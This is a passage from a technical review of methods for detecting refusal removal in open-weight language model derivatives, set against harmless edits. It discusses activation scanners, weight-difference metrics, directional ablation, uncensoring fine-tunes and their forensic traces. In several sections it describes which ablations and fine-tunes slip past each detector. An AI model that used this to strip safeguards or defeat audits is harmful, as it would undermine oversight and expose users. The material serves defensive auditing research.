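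The scanner reads one layer, while Xu and Sheng average many, so their numbers don't apply directly to it. Their paper also warrants some caution because its text puts standard derivatives above 0.80, which its own table contradicts, and its bibliography lists the wrong co-authors for Arditi's paper. Even so, the table gives good reason to doubt that a similarity below 0.8 is by itself a sign of tampering.

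The refusal direction can also turn in a model that refuses more than before. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three ordinary tasks in a row and mixed in safety examples. One method trained the model to reproduce safe answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's output scores. In Mistral, the first method turned the refusal direction further from the original, but it cut compliance with harmful HarmBench prompts by 51 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for the second. It also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by 53 points. In Llama, refusal largely survived even when the researchers erased the direction they had extracted from the fine-tuned model. They conclude that keeping the original direction does not reliably indicate safe behaviour.

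### How steady the readings are

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were official instruction-tuned releases, two were base models, two were ablated and three were uncensored fine-tunes. He first set the Tier 1 cut-offs at midpoints between these categories, so classifying the same models again would not have been a fair test. He instead used leave-one-out cross-validation, classifying each model with cut-offs computed from the other 13. The scanner got 10 of 14 right (71%), whether it used the harmful-content score alone or the lowest of the three concept scores. A standard 95% interval for that result runs from about 45% to 88%. On harmful content, the PASS cut-off ranged from 2.97σ to 4.55σ depending on which model he left out. He argues that two of the four errors were due to wrong category labels, because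 both models complied with nearly all the harmful requests he sent them.

The individual readings are also noisy. To estimate how much σ depends on the particular 16 pairs, Messenger drew 16 pairs at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated σ. Messenger did this 1,000 times for each model and concept and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Across the 42 combinations, the median interval was 3.36σ wide, more than twice the width of the WARNING band. The interval included the 3.5σ cut-off in 26 combinations and the 2.0σ cut-off in 14. A different set of prompts could have moved many of these models into another category.

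Single readings also tend to be too high, because the scanner fits the direction and measures the separation on the same 32 prompts. The difference between two group means is by construction the direction in which those means lie furthest apart, so accidental differences between the groups add to the gap. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts can only widen it further. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 8.37σ, above the top of its own interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ. Messenger says this bias is consistent among high readings. At the low end, however, the two base Llama models scored slightly below their intervals.

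Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead of the single reading. By that standard, only two of the seven official instruction-tuned models clear 3.5σ on harmful content, so an operator who adopted it without changing the cut-off would hold up most legitimate releases. It would be better to find the direction with some pairs and measure σ on others. Messenger suggests this for later versions, but kept the existing method so that results stayed comparable with the original scanner.

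Quantisation changes the readings much less. Messenger compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the largest change in any concept was 4.4%, from 5.67σ to 5.42σ for harmful content at 4 bits. That is well within both Tier 2's 20% allowance and the sampling noise. But the evidence comes from one official model, plus a check that one uncensored fine-tune kept the same very low score at 4 bits. The first preprint, *AMS* (2026), counted quantised copies among its 14 configurations. The journal article also has 14, but these are different models and none is a quantised copy.

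Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), published 17 days after the preprint, repeats the preprint's more confident account. It states that the geometric structure collapses when fine-tuning or abliteration removes safety training, and calls scanning quantised production models safe. The preprint had already reported that one model labelled uncensored passed unexpectedly. The journal article goes further, documenting edits that only rotate the direction and one fine-tune that left both σ and the direction largely intact.

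### Whether ρ only measures shrinkage

Ablation removes a component from every activation, which makes the activations shorter overall, so a low ρ might only reflect this shrinkage. To check, Hurtado divided each activation by its length before projecting it. If shrinkage explained the whole drop, ρ would have returned to about 1. Across two families of ablated models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it rose only slightly, from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, and every value stayed under his cut-off of 0.5. Shrinkage therefore accounts for a small part of the drop. He reports no such check for uncensored fine-tunes.

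### What the last token shows

Chat models wrap each message in a template of fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. The harmfulness direction appears at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction appears at the last token of the template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this separation on harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B had wrongly accepted. At the end of the request, their activations resembled those of refused harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those of accepted harmless requests. Without the closing markers, refusals of AdvBench prompts fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

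A scan therefore measures different things depending on whether it applies the chat template. Messenger specifies the final token but doesn't say whether the scanner applies the template to its prompts. His sample code for measuring a live server passes in a prompt without it. If the scanner does the same, σ mostly measures the model's representation of harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found barely changed when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

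Base models provide similar evidence. Arditi and colleagues compared the refusal directions of several chat models with activations in the base models they were trained from. Activations on harmful prompts already lay close to the refusal direction and activations on harmless ones did not, which suggests that safety training makes use of an existing distinction. According to its package page, the scanner may flag base models as unsafe, but in Messenger's fuller results the base version of Gemma 2 9B passed, scoring at least 5.29σ on all three concepts without any training to refuse. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B scored below 1σ on harmful content.

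### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so activations read at the end of the prompt come before much of the process that leads to a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied four of these models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain of reasoning, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses.

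The researchers then took 32 prompts for which the choice of reasoning decided whether the model complied. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the first sentence of reasoning often settled the outcome. For one prompt about identity theft, reasoning that began by trying to work out how someone might do it led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts. Reasoning that began by noting that someone was asking how to do it led to a score of 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome settled more gradually. Because the prompt is the same in every attempt, so are the activations at its last token, and they cannot be used to distinguish attempts that end in refusal from those that end in compliance.

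In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) intervened on the same Llama model's activations to reverse its refusals. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the intervention. The new reasoning alone kept 48% of the effect after the intervention stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on text the model hasn't yet written when the scan reads its activations.

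The refusal signal at the end of the prompt can also look normal in a model that goes on to comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the reasoning of several models. In many poorly aligned ones, the signal stayed strong while the model reasoned about a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

Hurtado accepts that ρ cannot detect refusal decisions made in this way and calls auditing reasoning models from activations alone an open problem. His labels add some uncertainty, because the guard model that sorted his models into uncensored and refusing was given only their final answers, without the reasoning. He suggests that some of the apparent misses among reasoning models may be labelling errors. Activations can be read during the reasoning, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* computed one version of its refusal direction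 that way. But the candidate must then generate text for every prompt, probably several times, so the check loses much of its speed advantage over asking the model harmful questions.

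## Telling directional ablation from fine-tuning

A checker who finds that a derivative no longer refuses may also want to know how its maker removed the refusals, because the method affects which other checks are reliable and can show that the model card is wrong. For instance, if the card describes a translation fine-tune, the model should not differ from its parent by a single direction missing from every layer. Ablation and fine-tuning both leave traces, but inferring the method from a trace is much harder than predicting the trace from the method.

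### Messenger's four classes

Messenger sorted the base and modified models in his set of 14 into four classes by class separation σ and direction similarity to an official release. The table gives both values for each checkpoint, along with its compliance on 20 harmful prompts. The last two rows show official releases for comparison.

| Checkpoint | Messenger's class | σ, harmful content | Direction similarity | Compliance |
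| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Training removal | 0.69 | not given | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Training removal | 0.48 | not given | 88% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Training removal | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Training removal | 1.38 | not given | 82% |
| Ablated Llama 3.1 8B | Ablation with collapse and rotation | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Ablated Gemma 2 9B | Ablation with rotation only | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
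| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Behavioural fine-tuning | 5.45 | "preserved" | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Official release | 5.67 | 1 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Official release | 4.66 | 1 | 5% |

In the training-removal class, the separation between harmful and benign prompts collapses. To check that this didn't depend on the choice of layer, Messenger scanned Dolphin 2.9 at every layer from 20% to 90% of its depth, and σ never rose above 1.4. His explanation is that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and benign requests differently. That can't be true of base models in general, because the base version of Gemma 2 9B passed the same scan. The class name is also misleading for the two Llama base models, since nobody removed anything from them.

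The 0.38 figure for Dolphin 2.9 may not measure similarity to its parent model. Messenger compared it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is a sibling if Dolphin's makers started from the Llama 3 base model. He reports that Dolphin's separation was 53% below the official model's. If he calculated this the same way as for the ablated Llama, the official model would have scored about 2.8σ, inside the scanner's own WARNING band.

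Ablation reduced separation in Llama 3.1 8B and changed its refusal direction. At layer 13, where the official model's separation peaks, separation fell 57%, from 5.67σ to 2.42σ, and the direction similarity between the two models was 0.55. The scanner reports a fall of only 41% because it compares each model at its own best layer, and the ablated model's best reading was 3.33σ.

The ablated Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its separation. Its σ at each layer was close to the official Gemma's. Both models fell below 3.5σ at two of the 30 layers Messenger scanned, and their lowest values, 3.12σ and 3.21σ, came at the same layer. A rule that flagged any model with a layer below 3.5σ would therefore have flagged the official release as well. Yet compliance rose from 5% to 100%, a much larger change than in the ablated Llama, whose official version already complied with 57% of the prompts.

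The uploader of the ablated Gemma gives a reason why the standard edit worked less well on that model. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention component and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. This normalisation includes multiplying each coordinate by its own learned gain, which can restore a direction that the edit removed. For example, suppose the edit removes r = (0.6, 0.8) and leaves an output of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48. In such a model, removing r from the weight matrices doesn't have the same effect as erasing it while the model runs, so the uploader used a different procedure.

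DarkIdol's separation was 5.45σ, close to the 5.67σ of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it stayed between 4.01σ and 5.45σ at every layer from 20% to 90% of the depth. Messenger also calls the model's direction preserved, although his tables include no cosine for it. He suggests, but has not verified, that the training may have changed mainly the last layers or the final step that picks words. Subtracting the official weights from DarkIdol's layer by layer would show where the changes are.

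Alternatively, the scanner may mostly measure the model's representation of harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found barely changed under such fine-tuning. DarkIdol would then look intact because it still recognises harmful requests, even if it complies with them.

### Testing the classes against the scanner's own rules

Messenger reports that the ablated Gemma failed Tier 2, which requires a direction similarity above 0.8 and a σ within 20% of the reference's. But at layer 33, where he compared it with the official model, it met both requirements, with a similarity of 0.83 and a σ about 15% lower (4.01 against 4.70). If each model's best layer is compared instead, as with the Llama, σ falls by less than 3%.

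Messenger justifies the verdict by saying that the similarity falls below 0.8 at most of the layers he scanned. The average over those layers was 0.84 and the lowest value was 0.70, so his claim is possible, but only if the remaining layers averaged more than 0.88. However, the scanner as he describes it reads only one layer, and the model passes at that layer. By the published rules, neither tier catches the ablated Gemma, just as neither catches DarkIdol.

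A stricter rule could flag a model whenever any layer drops below 0.8. That would catch the Gemma model, but Messenger compared no harmless fine-tunes with their parents, so he did not measure a false-alarm rate for Tier 2 under either rule. Xu and Sheng's figures are discouraging, since 0.83 is well inside the range they measured for ordinary fine-tunes.

Messenger's summary of the classes also makes the two ablations look more different than they are. It gives the Llama's similarity as about 0.30 and the Gemma's as about 0.83. The Llama figure is its lowest at any layer, and the Gemma figure is typical of the model. A like-for-like comparison still shows a clear gap, but a smaller one:

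| Direction similarity to the official release | Ablated Llama 3.1 8B | Ablated Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the official model's best layer | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Average over the scanned layers | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lowest of the scanned layers | 0.30 | 0.70 |

He also reports the length of the difference between the two models' unit direction vectors, which averaged 1.03 for the Llama and 0.52 for the Gemma. For unit vectors this length is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so it adds no evidence beyond the cosine.

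The paper gives DarkIdol's compliance both as 97% and as 19 of 20 prompts, which is 95%. Messenger sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The two figures agree if a partial answer counts as half, because 19 full answers and one partial answer make 19.5 of 20, or 97.5%. All 14 compliance scores fit this rule, including some, such as 57% and 38%, that would be impossible if only whole answers out of 20 were counted. On this reading, DarkIdol refused none of the 20 prompts.

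### Why the pattern does not identify the method

Fine-tuning and ablation each produced models in two of the classes. Fine-tuning collapsed the separation in the Dolphin models but left it intact in DarkIdol, while ablation produced one model that lost much of its separation and one that kept it. A checker who sees only the activations therefore can't tell which method was used. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, an official release, scored 1.39σ and complied with 95% of the prompts, almost exactly the profile of a Dolphin model.

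The classes also rest on very few examples. Messenger has one checkpoint for each of the two ablation patterns and one for behavioural fine-tuning. The 95% intervals for σ were 1.82 to 5.27 for the ablated Llama, 2.53 to 6.61 for the ablated Gemma and 2.36 to 6.08 for DarkIdol, so a different set of prompt pairs could have changed their order. Every model received the same pairs, so overlapping intervals don't rule out real differences between the models, but Messenger reports no interval for those differences. Hurtado adds one more case, an ablated Qwen 2.5 1.5B that passed Tier 1 and failed Tier 2. Under Messenger's scheme it would probably be classed with the Gemma as a rotation without collapse, although its architecture lacks the extra normalisation that the Gemma uploader blamed.

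The taxonomy is more useful as a warning about detectors, because it lists real models that each check misses and gives reasons for the misses. Messenger treats the four classes as the paper's main contribution and the detection rates as exploratory.

### Whether a high E1 indicates ablation

The weights look more promising. Removing a single direction makes a rank-one change to each edited matrix, so E1 is 1, whereas Altaf's ordinary fine-tunes spread their changes over many components. If uncensored fine-tunes also spread their changes this way, a cut-off on E1 would separate the two methods.

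Hurtado's results suggest that E1 does not distinguish directional ablation from fine-tuning. He fully fine-tuned six Qwen models, some on example answers and others on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reports that E1 stayed high even as the models became uncensored. He ran this as a control to see whether his detector would miss natural fine-tuning, and the high E1 suggests it would not. But the same result makes E1 less useful for identifying the method, because if ablated and fine-tuned models clear the cut-off equally often, clearing it does not change the odds between the two.

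The results for the six models are inconclusive because Hurtado gives none of their E1 values. "High" could mean 0.5, his cut-off when he uses E1 alone, or something close to 1. A score of 0.6 would still distinguish a fine-tune from the removal of a single direction, but some multi-direction ablations would score in the same range. All six models also come from one family. Narrow training data might explain why his results differ from Altaf's, because repeatedly training a model towards one behaviour may concentrate the change, but Hurtado didn't test this.

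His main evaluation can't fill the gap. The abstract describes the 57 uncensored models as public abliterations, but the appendix defines them as models whose makers had either ablated or fine-tuned them and whose answers a guard model had classified as unsafe. He doesn't report the size of each group or separate detection rates, so the 90% that E1 caught at a cut-off of 0.5 covers both groups in unknown proportions. Since all four of his combined detector's misses were ordinary ablations, it must have caught every uncensored fine-tune in the set, but we don't know how many there were.

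He also doesn't say whether DarkIdol was among them. Its E1 would be especially informative in this debate because it would show whether the weights reveal a fine-tune that the activations don't. Anyone with both sets of weights could calculate it.

### Traces that training would be unlikely to leave

E1 uses only the sizes of the components in the weight difference, but ablation also fixes their directions. In every matrix from which the maker removed r, the strongest left singular vector, u₁, is r. Fine-tuning changes each matrix according to that matrix's own inputs and errors, so there is no reason to expect the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection of one layer to have the same strongest direction.

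*Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of agreement between matrices in the same layer as a check, which flagged all 23 ablated public checkpoints and none of the 21 benign ones. The 23 included the ablated Llama and the ablated Gemma that Messenger had put in different classes. This is the best evidence so far that the weights reveal a common method where the activations differ. However, the test compared ablated models only with benign ones, so it does not show how an uncensored fine-tune would score.

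Hurtado measured how closely u₁ aligned with the reference model's refusal directions and used the result to filter E1. The filter didn't make his detector any better at clearing harmless edits. He wanted to detect whether somebody had removed refusal, and didn't examine whether this alignment separates ablated models from uncensored fine-tunes.

The formula also predicts the right singular vector, v₁, which is the pattern across hidden units. If a matrix was ablated, v₁ must point along the row rᵀW, which depends only on r and the original weights. A checker can take u₁ from the weight difference, multiply it by the reference matrix and see whether the result matches v₁. Neither Hurtado's detector nor Messenger's does this.

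Suppose again that r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and that the original matrix has rᵀW = (2, 1, 2). After ablation, v₁ is (2, 1, 2)/3 and its cosine with the predicted row is 1. The cosine is still 1 if the maker removes only half of the component along r. Now suppose a narrow fine-tune changes how the matrix writes along the same r, but only through the first hidden unit, so that v₁ = (1, 0, 0). The change still has rank one, with E1 = 1 and u₁ = r, but the cosine with the predicted row is only 2/3. In a real matrix the row has thousands of entries, so an accidental match would be very unlikely.

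This test would be harder to apply if a maker removed two directions of similar strength from a matrix, because their components would mix and the checker would have to compare several components at once. Further training after an ablation, or rescaling the edited weights, would make the match less clear. A positive result would show that somebody had removed a direction from the matrix, but not that the direction carried refusal.

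### Forensic comparisons of Gemma 4 derivatives

Hobbyists have published weight comparisons too. Abliterlitics is an open-source toolkit that compares uncensored derivatives with their originals, tensor by tensor (a tensor is a stored array of weights, usually a matrix). Its reports on two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 cover 35 derivatives. The reports have not been peer reviewed, and their author chose popular, recent models, so they describe what people download rather than a random sample.

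Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers ten ablations of a 48-layer model with 666 tensors. The edits fall into these groups:

| Pattern of the weight change | Ablations | Tensors changed | Layers changed | Share of the strongest component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One component per tensor | 5 | 12 to 66 | 6 to 33 | 97% to 100% |
| Nearly one component, across half the model | 1 | 329 | 48 | 94% |
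| Several components | 3 | 60 to 144 | 21 to 43 | 19% to 79% |
| Broad change to nearly every tensor | 1 | 620 | 48 | 60% |

Half of the ablations therefore match the textbook prediction of a rank-one change, but a checker who expected this of every ablation would misjudge several of the others. At least one spreads its change over so many components that E1 alone would probably miss it at a cut-off of 0.5.

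The shares are not exact E1 values. For the edit at 19%, a neighbouring column gives 94.5% as the share that a rank-one approximation could capture. The two columns should agree, because the strongest component is the best rank-one approximation. The report's measure of effective rank also seems to stop at 20, which suggests that some of the figures cover only the 20 strongest components. For the edits that touch most of the model, the strongest component's true share may be much lower than the table shows.

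E1 is zero divided by zero for any matrix the edit left unchanged. This affects the narrowest edit, which changed 12 matrices, all in layers 18 to 23. Hurtado's average covers the middle third of the stack, which in this model means 18 layers and 36 matrices. If the software counts the 24 unchanged matrices as 0, the average is 12/36, or 0.33, and a clear case of ablation falls below the cut-off of 0.5. If it skips them, the average is 1.

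Abliterlitics also compared the ten ablations with one another and found almost no similarity between their weight changes. For one of them, the cosine with every other edit was 0.06 or less. This is surprising because all ten makers tried to remove the same behaviour from the same model. If two makers remove directions whose cosine is c from a matrix that writes about equally strongly in every direction, the ordinary cosine between their weight changes is c². If Abliterlitics used that measure, a value of 0.06 would imply that c is about 0.24 for such a matrix.

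Prompt choice alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, since the directions that Joad and colleagues computed from small random sets of prompts stayed close to one another. The makers may have taken their directions from different layers or adjusted them by optimisation. A library of known ablations would therefore not help a checker recognise a new one.

Such a library would still catch copies. DreamFast, in *Gemma 4 E4B*, compared 23 derivatives of a smaller model and found two with identical weights under different names. The changes in another two had a cosine similarity of 0.99999, and neither uploader credited the other.

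DreamFast sorted these 23 derivatives by the kinds of tensor that differ from the original:

| Tensors changed | Derivatives | Number of tensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention output projections only | 3 | 21 to 29 |
| Attention output and MLP down-projections | 10 | 34 to 84 |
| The same, plus other attention matrices | 1 | 89 |
| MLP and related matrices, no attention | 1 | 152 |
| Seven types, in all 42 layers | 4 | 294 |
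| Twelve types, in all 42 layers | 4 | 345 or 381 |

The set of changed tensors separates full fine-tuning from a targeted edit fairly well, but fine-tuning a model after ablation can hide the ablation. All four models with 294 changed tensors had been fine-tuned, and the same tensors had changed in each. Two were fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, with no attempt to remove refusal, but the maker of at least one of the others had ablated it before fine-tuning it. A checker who only counted changed tensors would miss the ablation.

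A targeted footprint can also mislead. The maker of one of the ten models with edits to both writers had used the same kind of edit to remove, rather than refusal, a tendency to give neutral, hedging answers. The model's list of changed tensors looks just like that of a refusal ablation.

Counting changed tensors also exaggerates some edits. In three of the four models with the most changed tensors, the median change was close to zero and a few very large changes raised the average. DreamFast classifies these models inconsistently, counting them as ablations in one place and saying elsewhere that the whole group contains no ablations. The labels come from the uploaders' descriptions and the author's judgement, so they are weak evidence of the method actually used.

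### When rounding erases the trace

The 12B report also covers two LoRA fine-tunes whose intended weight change had rank two. Their maker merged the change into the original weights and saved the result in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent steps of about 0.8% of a weight's value. The average change was 0.05% of the original weights in one model and 0.09% in the other, so most weights rounded back to their original values, while a few scattered weights changed by a full step.

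A clean rank-two change would have only two components. In the merged files, the two strongest components held 63% and 77% of the measured energy, and the rest was rounding noise spread over all the others. Here, too, the analysis seems to cover only the 20 strongest components, so the real share of noise is probably larger. A checker would find a change of almost full rank in 211 tensors and could reasonably take it for a light full fine-tune. Abliterlitics notes that the rounding also removed most of the intended effect, so these files should behave much like the original model, despite the uploader's label.

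This problem affects ablation less. The average change in the ten ablations was between 0.8% and 3.5% of the original weights, which is at least the size of one rounding step, and most of the ablations kept a clear strongest component.

### No trained classifier yet

No published study appears to have trained a classifier to identify the removal method. Messenger assigned his classes by hand after reading the activation measurements and model cards, and DreamFast grouped models by inspecting lists of changed tensors. Hurtado's detector returns a score for refusal removal but does not identify the method used.

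Most of the features for such a classifier already exist, including E1, the agreement of u₁ between matrices, the match between v₁ and the predicted row, the set of changed tensors, and the direction similarity. Researchers still need a collection of models with reliable method labels, including enough uncensored fine-tunes to measure errors in both directions. They can't get all of those labels from model cards, because some cards don't describe the training and others use the same word for different procedures. Researchers could make the models themselves from a few known originals, but would then need separate public models to test whether the classifier still works on other people's edits.

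They would also have to remove duplicates, since the same weights under two names could otherwise appear in both the training and the test data. They would need more labels than just ablation and fine-tuning, because some derivatives have gone through both, and a rounded merge like those in the 12B report may keep too little of the edit to support either label.

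## Telling refusal removal from harmless edits

Almost every derivative has different weights from its original, so a hub that compares the two still needs to know whether the change removed the model's refusals. Ablation concentrates its change in one or a few components, but so do some harmless fine-tunes and merges, and some edits that make a model refuse more. Hurtado's audit therefore adds an activation measurement to the weight measurement, and he tested the combination on harmless edits as well as uncensored models.

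### Harmless edits with few components

A LoRA fine-tune can have a high E1 because its maker caps the rank of the change, and merging can pass that high value on. Suppose a maker mixes the reference model with another model in proportions 1 − t and t. Then

W_merged = (1 − t) W_reference + t W_other

ΔW = W_reference − W_merged = t (W_reference − W_other)

Multiplying by t scales every singular value equally, so the merge has the same E1 as the other parent, such as a LoRA fine-tune, however small that parent's share of the mixture. An equal merge with an ablated model has an E1 of 1, but it still writes half as strongly along the refusal direction as the original and may still refuse.

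Ordinary instruction training also affects the leading components, which reflect whatever the training emphasised, whether or not it relates to safety. In the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan traced some of the strongest directions to mathematical problem solving, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether a harmful weight change can be recognised by its directions, using five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the weight change made by safety training, then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 examples from an unsafe set. The two updates had about the same share of their energy in those directions. Keeping only that part of the maths update improved maths scores more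 than keeping a random part with equal energy, and the same selection made the harmful update more harmful. The directions therefore seem to matter for learning in general. This fine-tuning result doesn't rule out recognising an ablation, whose direction the maker takes from the model's activations.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in detecting a different kind of tampering. Its forensic method flags concentrated differences between a candidate and a reference, but a control model adapted for a harmless purpose also showed weight anomalies. The method therefore requires evidence beyond weight anomalies for its strongest verdict.

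### Edits that strengthen refusal

E1 also does not depend on the sign of the change, so an edit that exactly restored an ablated model's refusals would have the same E1 as the ablation.

Safety training itself may produce a concentrated change. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about three million parameters on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They then applied three kinds of safety training. The resulting weight changes acted on unsafe inputs through a few of their strongest components and barely affected safe inputs. Moving the weights further in the same direction made the model trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal.

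Hurtado cites this work as showing that safety fine-tuning is a low-rank edit, but the work's main text doesn't go that far. It gives no rank or energy share for the weight change, and it mostly examines the MLP matrix that reads from the residual stream, whereas E1 uses the one that writes to it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives a reason to expect the change to be concentrated in a few directions. Safety datasets often pair varied harmful prompts with refusals that open with the same words, and the paper identifies this repetition as one cause of gradients and activation changes with low stable rank.

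One method of strengthening refusal has an E1 of exactly 1. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute a refusal direction r in the usual way and then add to each writer matrix instead of subtracting from it:

W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. As in an ablation, the change has rank one and its left singular vector is r. The researchers applied the edit to nine chat models and asked each one 550 harmful questions. Refusal rates rose in all nine, by 0.2 to 18.2 percentage points. Yi 6B had the largest increase, from 81.3% to 99.5%. Compliance with harmless requests fell by at most 7.2 points.

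This edit and ablation give the same E1 and u₁, but they leave different amounts written along r. In the example matrix from the section on weights, rᵀW = (2, 1, 2) and the average row is (4/3, 4/3, 1/3). Ablation changes rᵀW to (0, 0, 0), while strengthening with α = 0.6 changes it to (2.8, 1.8, 2.2). The measure of lost writing, δ(r), is therefore 1 after ablation and 0 after strengthening. Hurtado's main detector doesn't use δ and relies on ρ to tell the two edits apart.

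Hurtado also ran a control with a different hardening method. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning models to answer harmful prompts with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. Hurtado applied this training to an already ablated model. Its refusal rate was 100%, compared with 12% without the training, yet E1 was still 1.0. E1 can therefore stay high after refusal has returned. The control doesn't show that hardening an intact model would give the same score, because the earlier ablation may account for the whole value.

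### Removing a direction that doesn't carry refusal

Hurtado's other control, which removed a direction orthogonal to the refusal direction, is a cleaner test of E1. The edited model had an E1 of 1.0 and a ρ of 0.99, and it still refused. A checker using only E1 would have wrongly reported a missing safeguard.

Edits like this have a practical use, because some chat models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) computes a direction for these false refusals, takes out any part that overlaps with the true refusal direction, and ablates the rest, either while the model runs or permanently in the weights. The permanent version removes one direction from each matrix it edits, so E1 would again be 1.

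Ablating the refusal direction can also leave most refusals in place. When Abu Shairah and colleagues ablated it in three models trained with extended refusals, the models still refused between 90.9% and 96.7% of harmful questions. Ordinary versions of the same models refused between 13.6% and 20.7% after ablation. All six ablated models are missing a single direction relative to their unedited versions, but only three lost most of their refusals.

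### Adding the two signals

Hurtado combines E1 with ρ, the share of the reference's harmful-benign gap that survives in the candidate. The two are on different scales, so he first standardises each by subtracting its average across a population of models and dividing by its standard deviation. Writing z for a standardised value, the score is

s = z(−ρ) + z(E1)

The minus sign makes a shrinking gap raise the score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both measures have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the population. Some typical cases then score as follows:

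| Hypothetical model | ρ | E1 | z(−ρ) | z(E1) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ablation | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Harmless full fine-tune | 0.90 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.67 | −2.67 |
| Uncensored reasoning model with its gap intact | 0.90 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Harmless removal of another direction | 0.99 | 1.0 | −1.30 | 1.33 | 0.03 |

The sum separates the first two models easily. The last two have nearly the same sum, although only one has lost its refusals. When the activation gap remains after an uncensoring edit, the audit has to rely on E1 to catch the model, so it also flags harmless edits with a high E1 and an intact gap. Any other way of combining ρ and E1 would have the same problem, because the two models have almost the same values on both.

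Hurtado's account of his own controls supports this. He reports that the combined detector flags both the true ablation and the removal at right angles, and he counts both as successes. But the second model still refused, so flagging it was a false alarm. The score rises with E1 and falls as ρ rises, so a detector that flags a model with a ρ of 0.99 and an E1 of 1.0 must also flag any model with the same E1 and a lower ρ. That would include a false-refusal edit that slightly reduced the gap.

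### The models in the test

Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 public models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, plus Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. Scoring each model meant downloading its full weights and running both the detector and the guard model on a single workstation, and he finished 71. The guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged 57 of these uncensored based on their answers to harmful prompts. He excluded the other 14 because they still refused, then added 37 harmless edits, for a total of 94 models.

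To check the labels, he ran a second guard, Granite Guardian, on the stored answers of 59 models. It comes from another developer and scores whether an answer is harmful rather than whether it is a refusal. The two guards disagreed on four models. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78.

The 14 excluded models seem to be mostly ones whose makers had tried and failed to remove refusal, which is the kind of edit most likely to cause a false positive in a weight check. Hurtado doesn't report how the detector scored them. On held-out families it wrongly flagged about 4 of the 37 harmless models. Including the 14 exclusions would put the false-positive rate between about 8% (4 of 51) and 35% (18 of 51), depending on how many of them it flagged.

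The 37 harmless edits included no safety-hardened models, which Hurtado says makes his false-positive rate optimistic. They also included no quantised copies. He mentions no edits that ablate a behaviour other than refusal, such as the Gemma 4 derivative whose maker removed its hedging.

### Results

For in-sample results, Hurtado set up and tested the detector on the same models. For held-out results, he tested each model family in turn with a cut-off set on the others. He chose each cut-off to maximise Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

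| Detector | In-sample AUROC | Held-out detection | Held-out false positives | Held-out balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ and E1 combined | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 0.90 (0.81–0.96) | 0.11 (0.03–0.22) | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) |
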